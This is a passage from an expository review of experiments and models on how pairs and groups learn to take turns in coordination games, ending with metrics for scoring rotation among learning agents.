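A safe third option gives players another way to avoid conflict. In *Compromise or Alternation?* (2026), 96 students played 20 rounds with each of three partners. They could coordinate on either player's favourite outcome, with payoffs adding up to 300, or on a compromise that paid each player 100. Alternating between the favourites paid each player 150 per round on average, and it was the most common strategy however unequal the two payoffs were. But pairs chose the compromise in 12% of rounds when the unequal payoffs were 250 and 50, and in 2% when they were 180 and 120. With the smaller gap, even the player with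 the lower payoff earned more than the compromise paid, and some pairs let one player have their favourite almost every time.

### Watching the other player move

In the experiments above that used rounds, players chose without seeing what the other was choosing. Hawkins and Goldstone tested whether seeing the other player's movements helps. They recruited 284 pairs online to play the Battle of the Exes by steering markers on a screen towards one of two targets. In the simultaneous condition, players picked a target and could not change course. In the real-time condition, they could change course while watching the other player's marker move. The worse target paid 1 cent and the better one paid either 2 or 4 cents. Pairs played 60 rounds when the better target paid 2 cents and 50 when it paid 4.

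Pairs who chose simultaneously collided in about 30% of rounds, far less often than in the mixed equilibrium, where they would collide in 56% of rounds with payoffs of 2 and 1 and in 68% with payoffs of 4 and 1. In real time, collisions fell to 16% because one player could turn away at the last moment. The average fairness score was 0.69 in both real-time conditions. When players chose simultaneously, it was 0.62 with the smaller payoff gap and 0.51 with the larger one. Only the difference between 0.51 and the real-time scores was statistically significant.

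But players can avoid collisions without a convention. Hawkins and Goldstone measured how well the last round predicts the next one with a score called surprisal, which is lower when play is more regular. In real time, surprisal averaged 0.56 with the larger payoff gap and 0.71 with the smaller one. In the simultaneous conditions, it was about 0.6 with either gap. With the smaller gap, players who could see each other worked out each round as it came. With the larger gap, they were slower to give way in the early rounds, but after about a fifth of the game they gave way sooner than players with the smaller gap, because they had settled on a regular pattern.

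Zhao's results seem to show the opposite, since continuous time halved the share of pairs who alternated. This is probably because Hawkins and Goldstone kept separate rounds, each with a single payoff at the end. Zhao's continuous games had no rounds, so players had to agree on how long a turn lasts as well as whose turn it is. They reached a first agreement faster than players with rounds and left mismatches sooner, but they had trouble moving from one player's favourite to the other's. With rounds, 82% of attempts to leave one favourite led straight to the other, compared with almost none in continuous time. In those continuous games, the player with the worse role switched first and the other followed in 61% of attempts, and the pair ended up back where they had started in 25%. During the last 30 seconds, players became less willing to stay at the other's favourite.

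If the missing clock is the problem, adding one should help. The published version of the study, *Taking turns in continuous time* (Zhao, 2021), adds a condition in which the game ran continuously but players saw a signal at regular intervals. The signal had no effect on payoffs, yet it greatly improved coordination and alternation. Boerner, Kimbrough and Modak (2025) found something similar in *Coordination in Time*, which studies a game without turns where traders earn money only if they come to market at the same moment. A public device that worked like a clock helped more than various private devices, probably because traders knew that everyone else could see it.

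### Teaching a partner

Players who can't talk can still show a partner how to take turns by accepting the worse option first. In the fishing game, a player who goes to the bad spot in round 1, the good one in round 2 and the bad one again in round 3 is regularly acting against their immediate interest. Cason and colleagues call such a player a teacher. Most learners needed only one hint. Turn-taking most often started with the teacher going to the bad spot in the first round and the learner going there in the second.

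Some learners took much longer. In one low-conflict match, the teacher alternated for 11 rounds while the partner went to the good spot every time. The partner began to alternate only after the teacher had apparently given up. The match then went on long enough for the teacher to earn back the loss.

The average payoffs per round show when teaching is worthwhile:

| | Low conflict | High conflict |
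|---|---|---|
| Both always Tough | 49 | 60 |
| Teacher whose partner learned | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| Partner who learned | 68 | 69.1 |
| Teacher whose partner did not learn | 48.3 | 54.2 |
| Partner who did not learn | 60.5 | 69.1 |
| Success rate needed to break even | 4% | 51% |
| Actual success rate | 48% | 32% |

In the low-conflict version, a failed attempt to teach lowered the teacher's payoff by less than a point per round, so teaching was worth trying even if it was unlikely to succeed. In the high-conflict version, teaching had to succeed more than half the time to be worth trying, but it succeeded in less than a third of cases. Teachers in that version averaged about 58 points per round, less than the 60 they would have earned if both players had always played Tough.

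The partner's payoffs may also help explain why teaching failed more often when conflict was high. In the high-conflict version, partners who never learned earned as much as those who did, because they collected 120 points whenever the teacher gave way. In the low-conflict version, partners who learned earned 7.5 points more per round than those who didn't.

This suggests that a player who understands turn-taking could profit by pretending not to understand it. Cason and colleagues looked for such players and found few. They examined 120 longer matches in which only one player had taken turns before and the pair failed to take turns. The experienced player was Soft at least once in 110 of them. In the low-conflict version, experienced players who were never Soft earned less than those who were, 56 points per round compared with 63. In the high-conflict version, both groups earned 63.

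Some people resist turn-taking even though they understand it. In all but one of the pairs that settled into fighting in Sibly and colleagues' experiment, one player had tried early on to start alternating. In a further experiment, 32 students played 14 rounds of the high-conflict game with each of five partners, without messages. Sibly and colleagues judged 13 students to be cooperative, because they accepted the worse role in a final round at least once and never broke off turn-taking at the end. Seven were self-seeking, taking turns and then refusing at the end. Six were competitive and never took turns, and six fitted no type. In a second group of 32 students, who could exchange messages, 21 were cooperative, 5 were self-seeking and none were competitive.

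Messages therefore seem to change what some people want to do, as well as what they understand. But the experiment can't fully separate these two effects, because a message can also explain the pattern to someone who has missed it.

### What players carry to the next partner

Players who have taken turns once are much more likely to do so again with someone new. In the fishing experiment, turn-taking in matches of more than four rounds depended on how many of the two players had already managed it with an earlier partner:

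| Players with experience of taking turns | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 7% |
| One | 28% | 24% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

As more players gained experience, the share of pairs taking turns in the low-conflict version rose from 18% in the first match to 52% in the last two. In the high-conflict version, it rose from 4% to 24%. When a pair with only one experienced player succeeded, that player was the teacher in 69% of cases.

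These differences are not purely an effect of experience, because experience was not assigned at random and people who succeeded in an early match may already have been more inclined to take turns. The 100% therefore describes pairs who knew the pattern and were probably also willing to follow it. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a theory in which players start from scratch with each new partner. Cason and colleagues compared their data with a version of Lau and Mui's strategy, in which players randomise until their moves differ and then alternate. This version predicted more turn-taking than they observed in early matches and less than they observed between experienced players.

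Other experiments agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size. In *Compromise or Alternation?*, pairs were more likely to alternate if both players had done so before than if neither had. When Zhao's students played in rounds, they coordinated 66% of the time in their first six games and 73% in their last six, but they did not improve in continuous time. Sibly and colleagues found almost no trend over five partners. Without messages, 9, 8, 8, 10 and 10 of 16 pairs took turns. However, more than half of these pairs took turns in the first pairing, so fewer people had anything left to learn.

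Players can also carry an idea of what is fair from one game to the next. Romero and Zhang had 144 students play five long games with different partners, with a 99% chance of another round after each one. Player 2 earned 10 points from their favourite outcome in every game, while player 1 earned between 10 and 50 from theirs. This inequality grew from game to game in half of the groups and shrank in the other half.

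Players who started with equal payoffs learned to alternate. This kept both their opportunities and their earnings equal, so they hadn't learned which to keep equal when the game became lopsided. Players who started with the most lopsided game faced this choice from the start. To equalise earnings, they had to play player 1's favourite outcome once for every five times they played player 2's. Those who succeeded often equalised earnings again in later games, although each new game required a different pattern.

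Players in the groups with shrinking inequality were therefore more likely to equalise earnings and less likely to alternate than those in the other groups. So the same lopsided game can lead to different conventions depending on what the players have done before. Very few pairs in either half settled on the outcome with the highest total.

### A model of how players learn

In most standard theories of learning, players repeat actions that have earned high payoffs or respond to what the other player has usually done. In the Battle of the Sexes, such learners settle on one player's preferred outcome, because they compare single actions and alternation is a sequence of actions. Some more elaborate models do learn to alternate, but they need thousands of practice rounds, while real players need about eight.

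Arifovic and Ledyard tried to close this gap with a model called Individual Evolutionary Learning. Each simulated player keeps a collection of plans. A plan is a sequence of actions, such as "Tough, then Soft", that the player repeats. The model works as follows:

1. Each player starts with a random collection of plans.
2. The player picks a plan and follows it. The more a plan would have earned against the partner's actual past moves, the more likely the player is to pick it.
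3. After each round, the player moves the first action of every plan to the end, so that the plans stay in step with the game.
4. The player makes small random changes to a few plans, which can alter an action or make the plan longer or shorter.
5. The player builds a new collection by repeatedly drawing two plans at random and keeping a copy of the one that would have earned more.

Over time, the collection fills with copies of whatever works best against this partner. With payoffs of 15 and 9, three simple plans would earn the following amounts per round:

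| Plan | Partner always Tough | Partner always Soft | Partner alternates, starting Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Tough | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Always Soft | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Tough, then Soft | 4.5 | 7.5 | 12 |

Of the three plans, alternating is best only against a partner who already alternates. If one player is Tough more often early on, the other does best by being Soft, which makes Tough even better for the first player. Two players who start with random plans therefore tend to drift towards the outcome that one of them prefers.

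The simulations show how strong this drift is. In each row of the next table, 2,500 simulated pairs played 40 rounds:

| Longest plan allowed | One player's favourite | Alternation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 action | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| 2 actions | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| 3 actions | 52% | 1% | 47% |
| 4 actions | 37% | 1% | 62% |

Plans of two actions make alternation possible, but few pairs do it. Longer plans only make it harder for the players to match each other. With plans of up to two actions and lopsided payoffs, the model closely matched the behaviour of people who saw only their own payoffs. In the simulations, 64% of pairs settled on one favourite and 6% alternated, compared with 65% and 5% in the experiment. But the model could not explain why 40% of pairs alternated when they knew all the payoffs.

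Arifovic and Ledyard had noticed that when people started alternating quickly, one of them had usually done so from the first round. That player could not have learned the pattern during the game. They therefore added "inspired" players, whose whole collection at the start consists of copies of the plan "Tough, then Soft". Inspired players can still drop the plan if it does badly. With symmetric payoffs, the results were:

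| Players in the pair | One player's favourite | Alternation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither inspired | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| One inspired | 0% | 91% | 9% |
| Both inspired | 15% | 61% | 24% |

One inspired player is nearly always enough for the pair to take turns, because alternating is then the best plan for the other player to learn. Two inspired players do worse because they face the same symmetry-breaking problem as before. Both start with Tough, then both switch to Soft, and they keep switching together until random changes put them out of step.

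In the model, the share of inspired players determines how many pairs alternate. If a quarter of players are inspired, 6% of pairs have two inspired players, 38% have one and 56% have none. Combining these shares with the table gives a prediction that 41% of pairs will alternate, close to the 40% of real pairs that did when players knew all the payoffs. But it also gives a prediction that 40% of pairs will settle on one player's favourite outcome, and only 30% did. Arifovic and Ledyard suggest that real players also care about fairness and stubbornly hold out for the better role, neither of which the model includes.

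The model fit much better for people who knew only their own payoffs, assuming 15% inspired players for symmetric payoffs and none for lopsided ones. This is weaker support than it seems, because Arifovic and Ledyard chose the share separately for each condition to match about 20 pairs. The difference in shares is also puzzling, since players who see only their own payoffs can't tell at the start whether the game is lopsided. Arifovic and Ledyard suggest that some players began with the idea of taking turns in both conditions but gave it up sooner in the lopsided game.

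### Children and other animals

The model takes the idea of alternating as given. Arifovic and Ledyard suggest that people bring it from earlier experience or work it out by analysing the game. Research on children indicates that the idea appears early. In *One for You, One for Me* (2016), Melis, Grocke and colleagues gave pairs of children and pairs of chimpanzees a task in which partners had to work together for a reward that only one of them could get each time. Children aged five and over took turns, which kept the collaboration going. The chimpanzees did not, and their collaboration tended to break down.

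Melis and colleagues argue that children can take turns in this way without caring about the other player. A child only has to realise that a partner who never gets anything will stop helping. In the Battle of the Sexes, by contrast, a player who always gets the worse role still earns something and may do best to keep accepting it.

Some animals do take turns in other settings. Cason and colleagues cite an experiment by Harcourt and colleagues (2010) in which pairs of stickleback fish took turns to resolve conflicts over coordinated movement. Turn-taking can therefore arise without the strategic reasoning that Melis and colleagues attribute to five-year-olds.

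## Can groups larger than two establish a rotation?

Two players can start alternating as soon as they make different moves, because that round settles both who goes first and who goes second. In a larger group, a round with a single winner settles only one place in the order. Groups of three or four people still sometimes establish a rotation. But when 20 people decide separately whether to enter a market, the number who enter comes close to the market's capacity without any visible order of turns.

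Larger groups have more orders to choose from. Two players have only one cyclic order, since A, B, A, B and B, A, B, A differ only in where they start. Four players have six, and ten have 362,880. Collisions also become more likely. If four players each claim a resource or yield it, 11 of the 16 possible combinations have more than one claimant, compared with one of four for a pair.

Larger groups also have more trouble telling who broke the rotation. In a pair, each player can usually work out the other's move from their own payoff. In a larger group, a player who collides knows that somebody claimed the resource out of turn, but may not know who. Retaliating by claiming the resource every round hurts everyone, including those who kept to their turns.

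### Four agents and four slots

Suppose four software agents share a server whose processor slots come in a repeating frame of four. An agent that claims a slot alone keeps it in every later frame, and the others stop claiming it. When a free slot comes up, each of the *m* agents that don't yet have a slot claims it with probability 1/*m*. Once all four have a slot, they are in a perfect rotation.

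An attempt succeeds if exactly one agent claims the slot. Any of the *m* agents could be that one, and the other *m* − 1 must all hold back, so the chance of success is:

*m* × (1/*m*) × (1 − 1/*m*)^(*m* − 1) = (1 − 1/*m*)^(*m* − 1)

The average number of attempts needed is 1 divided by this chance.

| Agents still without a slot | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
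| 4 | 27/64, or 42% | 2.37 |
| 3 | 4/9, or 44% | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1/2, or 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 1, or 100% | 1 |

The full rotation therefore takes about 7.6 attempts at free slots on average, or about 9.5 rounds when the rounds for slots that already have an owner are included. Ten agents with ten slots would need about 23 attempts. The number of attempts grows far more slowly than the number of possible orders because the agents settle one place at a time and any order will do.

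This works only if the agents can observe each other's claims. Otherwise, an agent could unknowingly claim a slot that another already had. They also use these observations to adjust their probabilities of claiming a slot. If they kept the probability at 1/4, they would need 11.4 attempts on average, largely because the last agent would keep passing up a slot that no other agent was claiming.

The agents must also be willing to follow the rule. At the start, an agent that follows it has about an 11% chance of winning any given free slot. An agent that claims every free slot while the others follow the rule has a 42% chance. If all four claimed every free slot, nobody would ever get one. The rule therefore suits radio protocols, where a designer can program every device to follow it, better than it suits people with no such designer.

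### Two drivers and four drivers

Helbing and colleagues studied both pairs and groups of four in their route-choice game. Two drivers who both take the freeway get 0 each, and two who alternate average 100. The participants could not talk and played at least 300 rounds. Seventeen of the 24 pairs established lasting alternation.

Most took a long time to establish lasting alternation. Average payoffs clustered near 0 in the first 50 rounds and near 100 only towards the end. In one pair that Helbing and colleagues present as typical, lasting alternation began after about round 220. Pairs in the fishing game usually needed only a few rounds. The drivers may have been slower partly because they did not get a full payoff table. They learned from the instructions what they would get if both took the freeway, but for a split they learned only the average payoff and that the freeway driver would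 profit at the other's expense. The stakes were also low. At one cent per 100 points, a driver who alternated for all 300 rounds earned only 3 euros from it.

Helbing and colleagues attribute the delay to how rarely drivers find the pattern by chance. They define a cooperative episode as one in which drivers who are split evenly between the roads all swap in the next round. Let *r* be the probability that a driver changes road from one round to the next. Both drivers in a pair change with probability *r*², and half of these changes are in opposite directions, so the first episode takes 2/*r*² rounds on average. Four drivers must all change at once, which has probability *r*⁴. Only 6 of the 16 combinations of directions have two drivers moving each way, so the average wait is 8/(3*r*⁴) rounds.

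| How often each driver changes road | Average wait, two drivers | Average wait, four drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 rounds | 43 rounds |
| 30% | 22 rounds | 329 rounds |
| 20% | 50 rounds | 1,667 rounds |

The wait grows much faster with group size for the drivers than for the slot agents, because the drivers must all choose correctly in the same round, while the slot agents keep each partial success.

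The formula fitted the experiments with pairs well, but it assumes that drivers change roads independently, and it gives only the time to the first episode. Many early episodes did not last, because the driver whose turn it was to leave the freeway could do better by staying. According to the curve that Helbing and colleagues fitted to their data, half of the successful pairs needed more than about seven episodes before the pattern lasted. Successful pairs differed most from the others in how often they changed roads after a round in which both got 0. A hint that "variable, situation-dependent decisions" would improve their results led people to change roads 75% more often, which made alternation more likely.

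Helbing and colleagues built a reinforcement-learning model to explain how drivers learn the pattern. Simulated drivers adjust their habits based on the points they earn. Each driver has a rule for every situation, such as "if I had the freeway to myself, stay on it". When a situation comes up again, the driver reverses the rule if the average payoff since it last came up is below the average of the last two rounds. Drivers also reverse rules at random, with a probability that falls from about 8% when they average 0 points to zero when they average 100, so they stop experimenting once alternation works.

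The simulated drivers always take the freeway at first, but eventually learn to leave it after having it to themselves. This takes them about as long as it takes people, and they never learn to alternate without the random changes. They can learn to do so because the model evaluates a response by its results over several rounds, which include both the loss on the side road and the gain from the next turn on the freeway.

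Stark, Helbing and colleagues (2008), in *Alternating cooperation strategies in a Route Choice Game*, describe what happened when the 24 pairs then merged into 12 groups of four. The payoffs were now:

| Drivers on the freeway | Each freeway driver gets | Each side-road driver gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −300 | −300 |
| 1 | 600 | −200 | 0 |
| 2 | 300 | −100 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
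| 4 | −300 | – | −300 |

Total payoff is highest when two drivers are on each road, a split called the system optimum. It is not an equilibrium, because a side-road driver who joins the freeway gets 0 instead of −100. Once three drivers are on the freeway, nobody can gain by changing roads. To share the optimum fairly, two drivers have to swap roads with the other two, so two people take each turn instead of one.

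The results depended entirely on what the players had learned in pairs:

| Members who had alternated in their earlier pair | Groups | Groups that took turns | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 7 | 7 | 77 |
| Two | 3 | 0 | −19 |
| None | 2 | 0 | −35 |

The seven successful groups took turns even though their members could not see who had chosen which road. In the three mixed groups, two people who knew the pattern failed to teach it to the other two. In a pair, a partner can see a teacher give way and can give way in return, but when a driver in a group of four takes the side road, the others see only a change in the numbers, and the person who benefits may never notice.

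There were only 12 groups, and people who had alternated in pairs may already have been more willing to cooperate. But other evidence also suggests that experience matters. Helbing and colleagues report that groups of four new players rarely managed to take turns within 300 rounds. Because their attempts to share the roads failed, the groups without enough experienced members earned less than the 0 they would have got by keeping three drivers on the freeway.

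### Markets that fill to capacity

In a market-entry game, each player decides whether to enter a market that becomes less profitable as more players enter. *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players* (Sundali and Seale, 1995) reports experiments with 20 players who knew the market's capacity. The number of entrants quickly came close to the equilibrium, although players followed very different policies. *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* describes the same pattern when capacity varied, and the differences between players did not shrink with practice.

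Zwick and Rapoport charged a fee to enter a market that only a fixed number of firms could enter profitably. Even the total number of entrants did not converge to equilibrium.

The number of entrants can be near capacity whether players rotate, enter at random, or leave entry to a fixed group. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, argue that earlier experiments were poorly suited to showing which pattern players would eventually learn, because those experiments either changed the capacity repeatedly or ended after 20 rounds. They ran the same game for 100 rounds with three levels of feedback. Some players saw only their own payoffs and did not know the rules of the game. Others knew the payoff rule and saw how many players had entered. A third set also saw each person's choice and payoff.

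With either of the first two kinds of feedback, groups approached an equilibrium only near the end. When players could see individual choices, groups got there much faster, but they did so by splitting into people who always entered and people who always stayed out, not by taking turns. The two learning theories that Duffy and Hopkins tested correctly predicted this split, but neither explains why it happened sooner when players could see individual choices. This information may have helped players recognise who was determined to enter.

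The payoffs may explain why nobody insisted on a turn. In this game, entering pays *r*(*c* − *k*) more than staying out, where *c* is the capacity, *k* is the number of entrants and *r* sets how much crowding costs. The table shows an example with ten firms, a capacity of 4.5 and an *r* of 1:

| Firms that enter | Each entrant's gain over staying out | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
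| 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

In equilibrium four of the ten firms enter, and crowding leaves them only 0.5 each. If the firms rotated four at a time, each would gain an average of 0.2 per round, and none would want to enter out of turn because a fifth entrant would lose money. Letting in only two at a time would raise the average to 0.5, but any firm waiting its turn could then gain 1.5 by entering early. The more valuable rotation is therefore harder to sustain.

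### Taking turns at a chore

Groups can also rotate an unpleasant task. In the volunteer's dilemma, everybody benefits if at least one member does the task, but each would prefer somebody else to do it. In *The emergence of conventions in the repeated volunteer's dilemma* (Przepiorka, Bouman and de Kwaadsteniet, 2021), groups of three played 48 rounds. If anybody volunteered in a round, each member received 80 cents, and each volunteer paid 50 cents. If nobody volunteered, they all got nothing.

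Three players who take turns volunteering each earn 30 cents in the round when they volunteer and 80 cents in the other two, an average of 63 cents. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player volunteers with probability 21% and expects to earn only 30 cents per round. As in the Battle of the Sexes, players don't need threats to keep to their turns, because a player who skips a turn gets nothing instead of 30 cents.

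Diekmann and Przepiorka (2016), in *Take one for the team!*, found that groups with equal costs took turns, while in groups with unequal costs the member with the lowest cost did most of the volunteering. According to *The Courtesy Game* (Heinrich, Meemann and colleagues, 2025), half of the observations in the equal-cost groups were part of a turn-taking cycle.

Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the comparison and added new conditions. In some, one member had a lower or higher cost than the others. In others, all costs were equal but one member's decision field was pink instead of blue. The special role either stayed with one person or moved at random each round. Members always saw who had volunteered. The percentages below are shares of rounds, and a pattern counts only if it lasts for at least three rounds in a row:

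| Costs in the group | Special role | All three take turns | Member in the special role volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 cents | None | 34% | – |
| All 50 cents, one member in pink | Fixed | 42% | 0% |
| All 50 cents, one member in pink | Random | 25% | 18% |
| One member pays 30 cents | Fixed | 7% | 30% |
| One member pays 30 cents | Random | 1% | 54% |
| One member pays 60 cents | Fixed | 32% | 1% |
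| One member pays 60 cents | Random | 27% | 2% |

Rotation nearly disappeared when one member had a lower cost of volunteering than the others, but one member having a higher cost made little difference. If the lower cost moves between members at random, the group doesn't need a fixed order, because leaving the task to whoever currently has the lower cost keeps the group's costs down and is fair in the long run.

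Generosity did not help groups take turns either. In the first experiment, groups of more generous people took turns less often, apparently because too many volunteered at once. Przepiorka and colleagues estimate that in round 5, a fairly generous group had more than one volunteer 32% of the time, compared with 23% for a more selfish group. Between rounds 5 and 45, turn-taking rose from 14% to 42% in the more selfish group but only from 13% to 29% in the generous one. In the second experiment, generosity had no significant effect on turn-taking.

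*The Role of Reinforcement Learning in the Emergence of Conventions* (2022) tests what a learner needs to find this three-way rotation. Its simulated players use Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each choice. Players rarely established a rotation of all three when they chose one action at a time based on their own last two actions. They did establish one when they chose plans for up to three rounds ahead. For example, all three can follow the plan "wait, wait, volunteer" if each starts it in a different round. But these players sometimes took 100 rounds to settle into the rotation, longer than people took on average.

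### What separates groups that rotate

Equal costs are the condition for rotation with the clearest experimental support, because Przepiorka and colleagues changed one member's cost and kept the rest of the game the same. More precisely, rotation requires that no member be the obvious choice to take the worse role every time.

The effect of group size is less certain. Four people can take turns if all of them already know how, so size seems to matter mainly while a group is still working out how to rotate. The 20 players in the market-entry experiments had little to gain from rotating, so those experiments don't show that groups of that size are too large to do it.

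Players settle into roles more easily when they can see what each member chose, but they may then keep those roles permanently. In the market-entry game, the players who stayed out lost little by doing so. In the volunteer's dilemma, a permanent volunteer would earn 30 cents a round while the others earned 80, so that person would have a strong reason to want a change. This difference probably explains why seeing individual choices was associated with fixed roles in the market-entry game and rotation in the volunteer's dilemma, but no experiment has varied the earnings gap between roles within a single game. Groups can also rotate without seeing individual choices, as the experienced drivers did.

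## How can rotation be told apart from chance, monopoly and lockstep?

Suppose two agents, A and B, share a server with one free slot per minute. These are four possible records of who got the slot over eight minutes:

| Slots in order | How the agents shared them | Longest wait for either agent |
|---|---|---|
| ABABABAB | Strict alternation | 1 minute |
| ABBAABBA | Regular double turns | 2 minutes |
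| AABABBBA | Coin tosses | 3 minutes |
| AAAABBBB | Two monopolies with one swap | 4 minutes |

In all four rows, each agent gets four slots and no slot is wasted. Hawkins and Goldstone's efficiency and fairness scores are therefore 1 in every row, and no other score based on totals could tell the schedules apart. But an agent whose job has to run at least every three minutes could use only the first two schedules.

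Totals are even less informative in larger groups. If A and B alternate and a third agent, C, never wins a slot, the fairness score is 0. Papadopoulos and colleagues exclude agents that never win, which raises the score to 1 even though C gets no slots.

### Scoring the order of turns

In perfect alternation, each of *n* agents gets the resource alone exactly once in every window of *n* consecutive rounds. This forces a fixed order, because when the window moves forward by one round, the agent whose win drops out must win the round that comes in.

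The alternation (ALT) metrics of Papadopoulos and colleagues score each window from 0 to 1 and average the results. Two of the six metrics are:

EALT = *w* × *f* / *n*²

CALT = (*f* / *τ*)² × *s* / (*n* × (*n* − 1))

Here *w* is the number of single-winner rounds in the window, and *f* is the number of agents that reached the resource at least once, alone or in a collision. *τ* (tau) is the total number of arrivals, counting every agent in a collision, and *s* is the number of agents that did not reach the resource in each round, summed over all rounds.

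Take three agents and six rounds, won by A, B, C, then A and B together, then C, then A. There are four windows of three rounds:

| Window | *f* | *w* | *τ* | *s* | EALT | CALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C, A+B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| C, A+B, C | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| A+B, C, A | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Average | | | | | 0.75 | 0.60 |

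In the second window, for example, EALT is 2 × 3/9 and CALT is (3/4)² × 5/6. The third window has the same scores, although C is the only agent that wins alone. A stricter metric, AALT, divides the number of agents that win alone exactly once by *τ*. It is 0 for the third window and 0.5 for the second and fourth.

With two agents, a window in which each wins once has a CALT of 1, and a window in which the same agent wins twice has a CALT of 0.25. Strict alternation therefore scores 1, and the schedule with one swap scores 0.36. But the regular double turns and the coin tosses both score 0.68, because each has four mixed windows out of seven. CALT measures how close play is to strict alternation, so it can miss other kinds of order. It also doesn't measure fairness. The Thue-Morse order, which keeps the discounted totals of patient players closest together, scores only 0.79 over its first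 eight turns.

### What chance alone produces

A score of 0.5 means little unless we know what agents would score by acting at random. Papadopoulos and colleagues calculated this baseline for the Honey-Jar Game, in which each agent starts two steps from the jar and repeatedly chooses whether to move or stay. Each round, or episode, ends when any agent reaches the jar. If two agents toss a fair coin for each choice, one arrives first in 81.5% of episodes, and they arrive together in the rest.

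The expected CALT follows from the three kinds of window:

- In 66% of windows, both episodes have a single winner. The winners differ half the time, so the average score is (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625.
- In 30%, one episode has a single winner and the other is a collision, which scores (2/3)² × 1/2, or 0.22.
- In the remaining 3%, both episodes are collisions and the score is 0.

The weighted average is 0.48, and a simulation of 10,000 episodes gave 0.486. With ten agents, the baseline falls to 0.11 because only 19% of episodes have a single winner. Raw scores from groups of different sizes are therefore comparable only relative to their own baselines.

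Pairs of the same random agents score highly on the usual measures, with an efficiency of 0.82 and a fairness of 0.97. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that earlier studies of the Battle of the Exes did not consistently report a random baseline.

### Learners in the Honey-Jar Game

Papadopoulos and colleagues then trained groups of two to ten Q-learning agents. An agent that reached the jar alone got 100 points. When some but not all of the agents collided, each got 100 divided by the size of the whole group, or by the square of that size in a harsher version. Training lasted from 1,000 episodes for pairs to 385,281 for groups of ten. The agents at first chose at random 90% of the time, and this share fell to 0.4% over the first three quarters of training. Some groups saw only the agents' current positions, while others also saw who had won the previous episode.

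The table gives results for the milder collision penalty. The percentages are differences from random play:

| Agents | Reward fairness, no memory | EALT, random play | EALT, no memory | EALT, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.651 | 0.522 (−20%) | 0.513 (−21%) |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.545 | 0.200 (−63%) | 0.203 (−63%) |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.410 | 0.087 (−79%) | 0.099 (−76%) |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.251 | 0.029 (−88%) | 0.109 (−57%) |
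| 10 | 0.99 | 0.183 | 0.014 (−92%) | 0.166 (−10%) |

Reward fairness, which compares the agents' total points, was above 0.9 in all the larger groups without memory. It was less reliably high with memory, at only 0.64 for three agents. On the alternation metrics, the learners did worse than random play in every group, except that a squared version of EALT was 5% to 7% above random for ten agents with memory.

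Pairs settled into a monopoly, as their low reward fairness shows. The scores of the larger groups without memory point to crowding, although Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the larger groups, too, as concentrating access more than chance would. If one of ten agents won every episode alone, EALT would be 0.1. The ten-agent groups without memory scored 0.014, so at most 14% of their episodes had a single winner. In most of the other episodes, several agents must have arrived together and received the same small payment, so reward fairness could reach 0.99 with hardly any turn-taking.

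The payoffs encourage this because an agent that joins a crowd at the jar still gets 10 points unless all ten agents join, while an agent that holds back gets nothing in that episode. Replacing the fixed payment with an equal split of the prize lowered CALT by about 10% in groups of three and made almost no difference in groups of eight or ten, so the failure does not depend on the fixed payment.

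An agent without memory starts every episode in the same situation. Once it has settled on a fixed rule, it will make the same moves each time, apart from rare random ones, so it cannot claim the jar in one episode and hold back in the next. Papadopoulos and colleagues write that both kinds of agent could represent a rotation, but this seems true only of the agents with memory. Those agents need to know only the last winner, whatever the group size, because a fixed order then determines who goes next. They therefore failed to rotate because they did not learn to.

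According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, rotation is hard to learn partly because an agent that yields now may wait many episodes for its reward, and simple learners struggle to connect the reward to the earlier yielding. The other agents are also learning, so the effect of yielding keeps changing. CALT rose while the agents were still experimenting, then dropped below the random baseline as they settled.

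The recovery of the ten agents with memory is probably not a sign of turn-taking. Remembering the winner greatly increases the number of situations an agent has to learn about, and many of those situations may rarely have come up in training, so the agents' behaviour may have stayed closer to random. Their CALT was still 57% below the baseline.

These results are weak evidence about other learners. Papadopoulos and colleagues used one set of learning parameters and one family of games, and they present the agents as a way to expose flaws in the usual scores. They also tried a deep Q-network, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, on three agents without memory. It scored 0.126 on CALT, against 0.134 for the simpler learners and 0.359 for random play. No network could have settled into a rotation from positions alone, so this test does not show whether a stronger learner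 with memory would succeed. In the volunteer's dilemma, Q-learners that chose plans for several rounds at a time did learn to rotate. The results also may not apply to agents that can read a longer history or already know what taking turns means.

### A faster score and what it misses

ALT metrics take longer to compute as groups grow, because each window contains more rounds. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a cheaper alternative called Rotational Periodicity. It averages two scores for each agent and then averages the results over the group:

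- The rhythm score compares the agent's average wait between wins with the ideal wait of *n* − 1 rounds, dividing the smaller by the larger.
- The frequency score is 1 minus the gap between the agent's wins and its fair share, as a fraction of that share. It is 0 for an agent with twice its share or more.

Computing this measure took 0.7 seconds for the longest run with ten agents, compared with 13 seconds for one ALT score. In a timing test with artificial records, it was more than 1,200 times faster for 2,000 agents. Across 20 sets of Q-learners and 10 random baselines, it ranked the results in almost the same order as the ALT metrics, with rank correlations of at least 0.95.

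Applied to the four server schedules, however, it fails in the case that matters most:

| Slots in order | CALT | Rhythm | Frequency | Rotational Periodicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABABABAB | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
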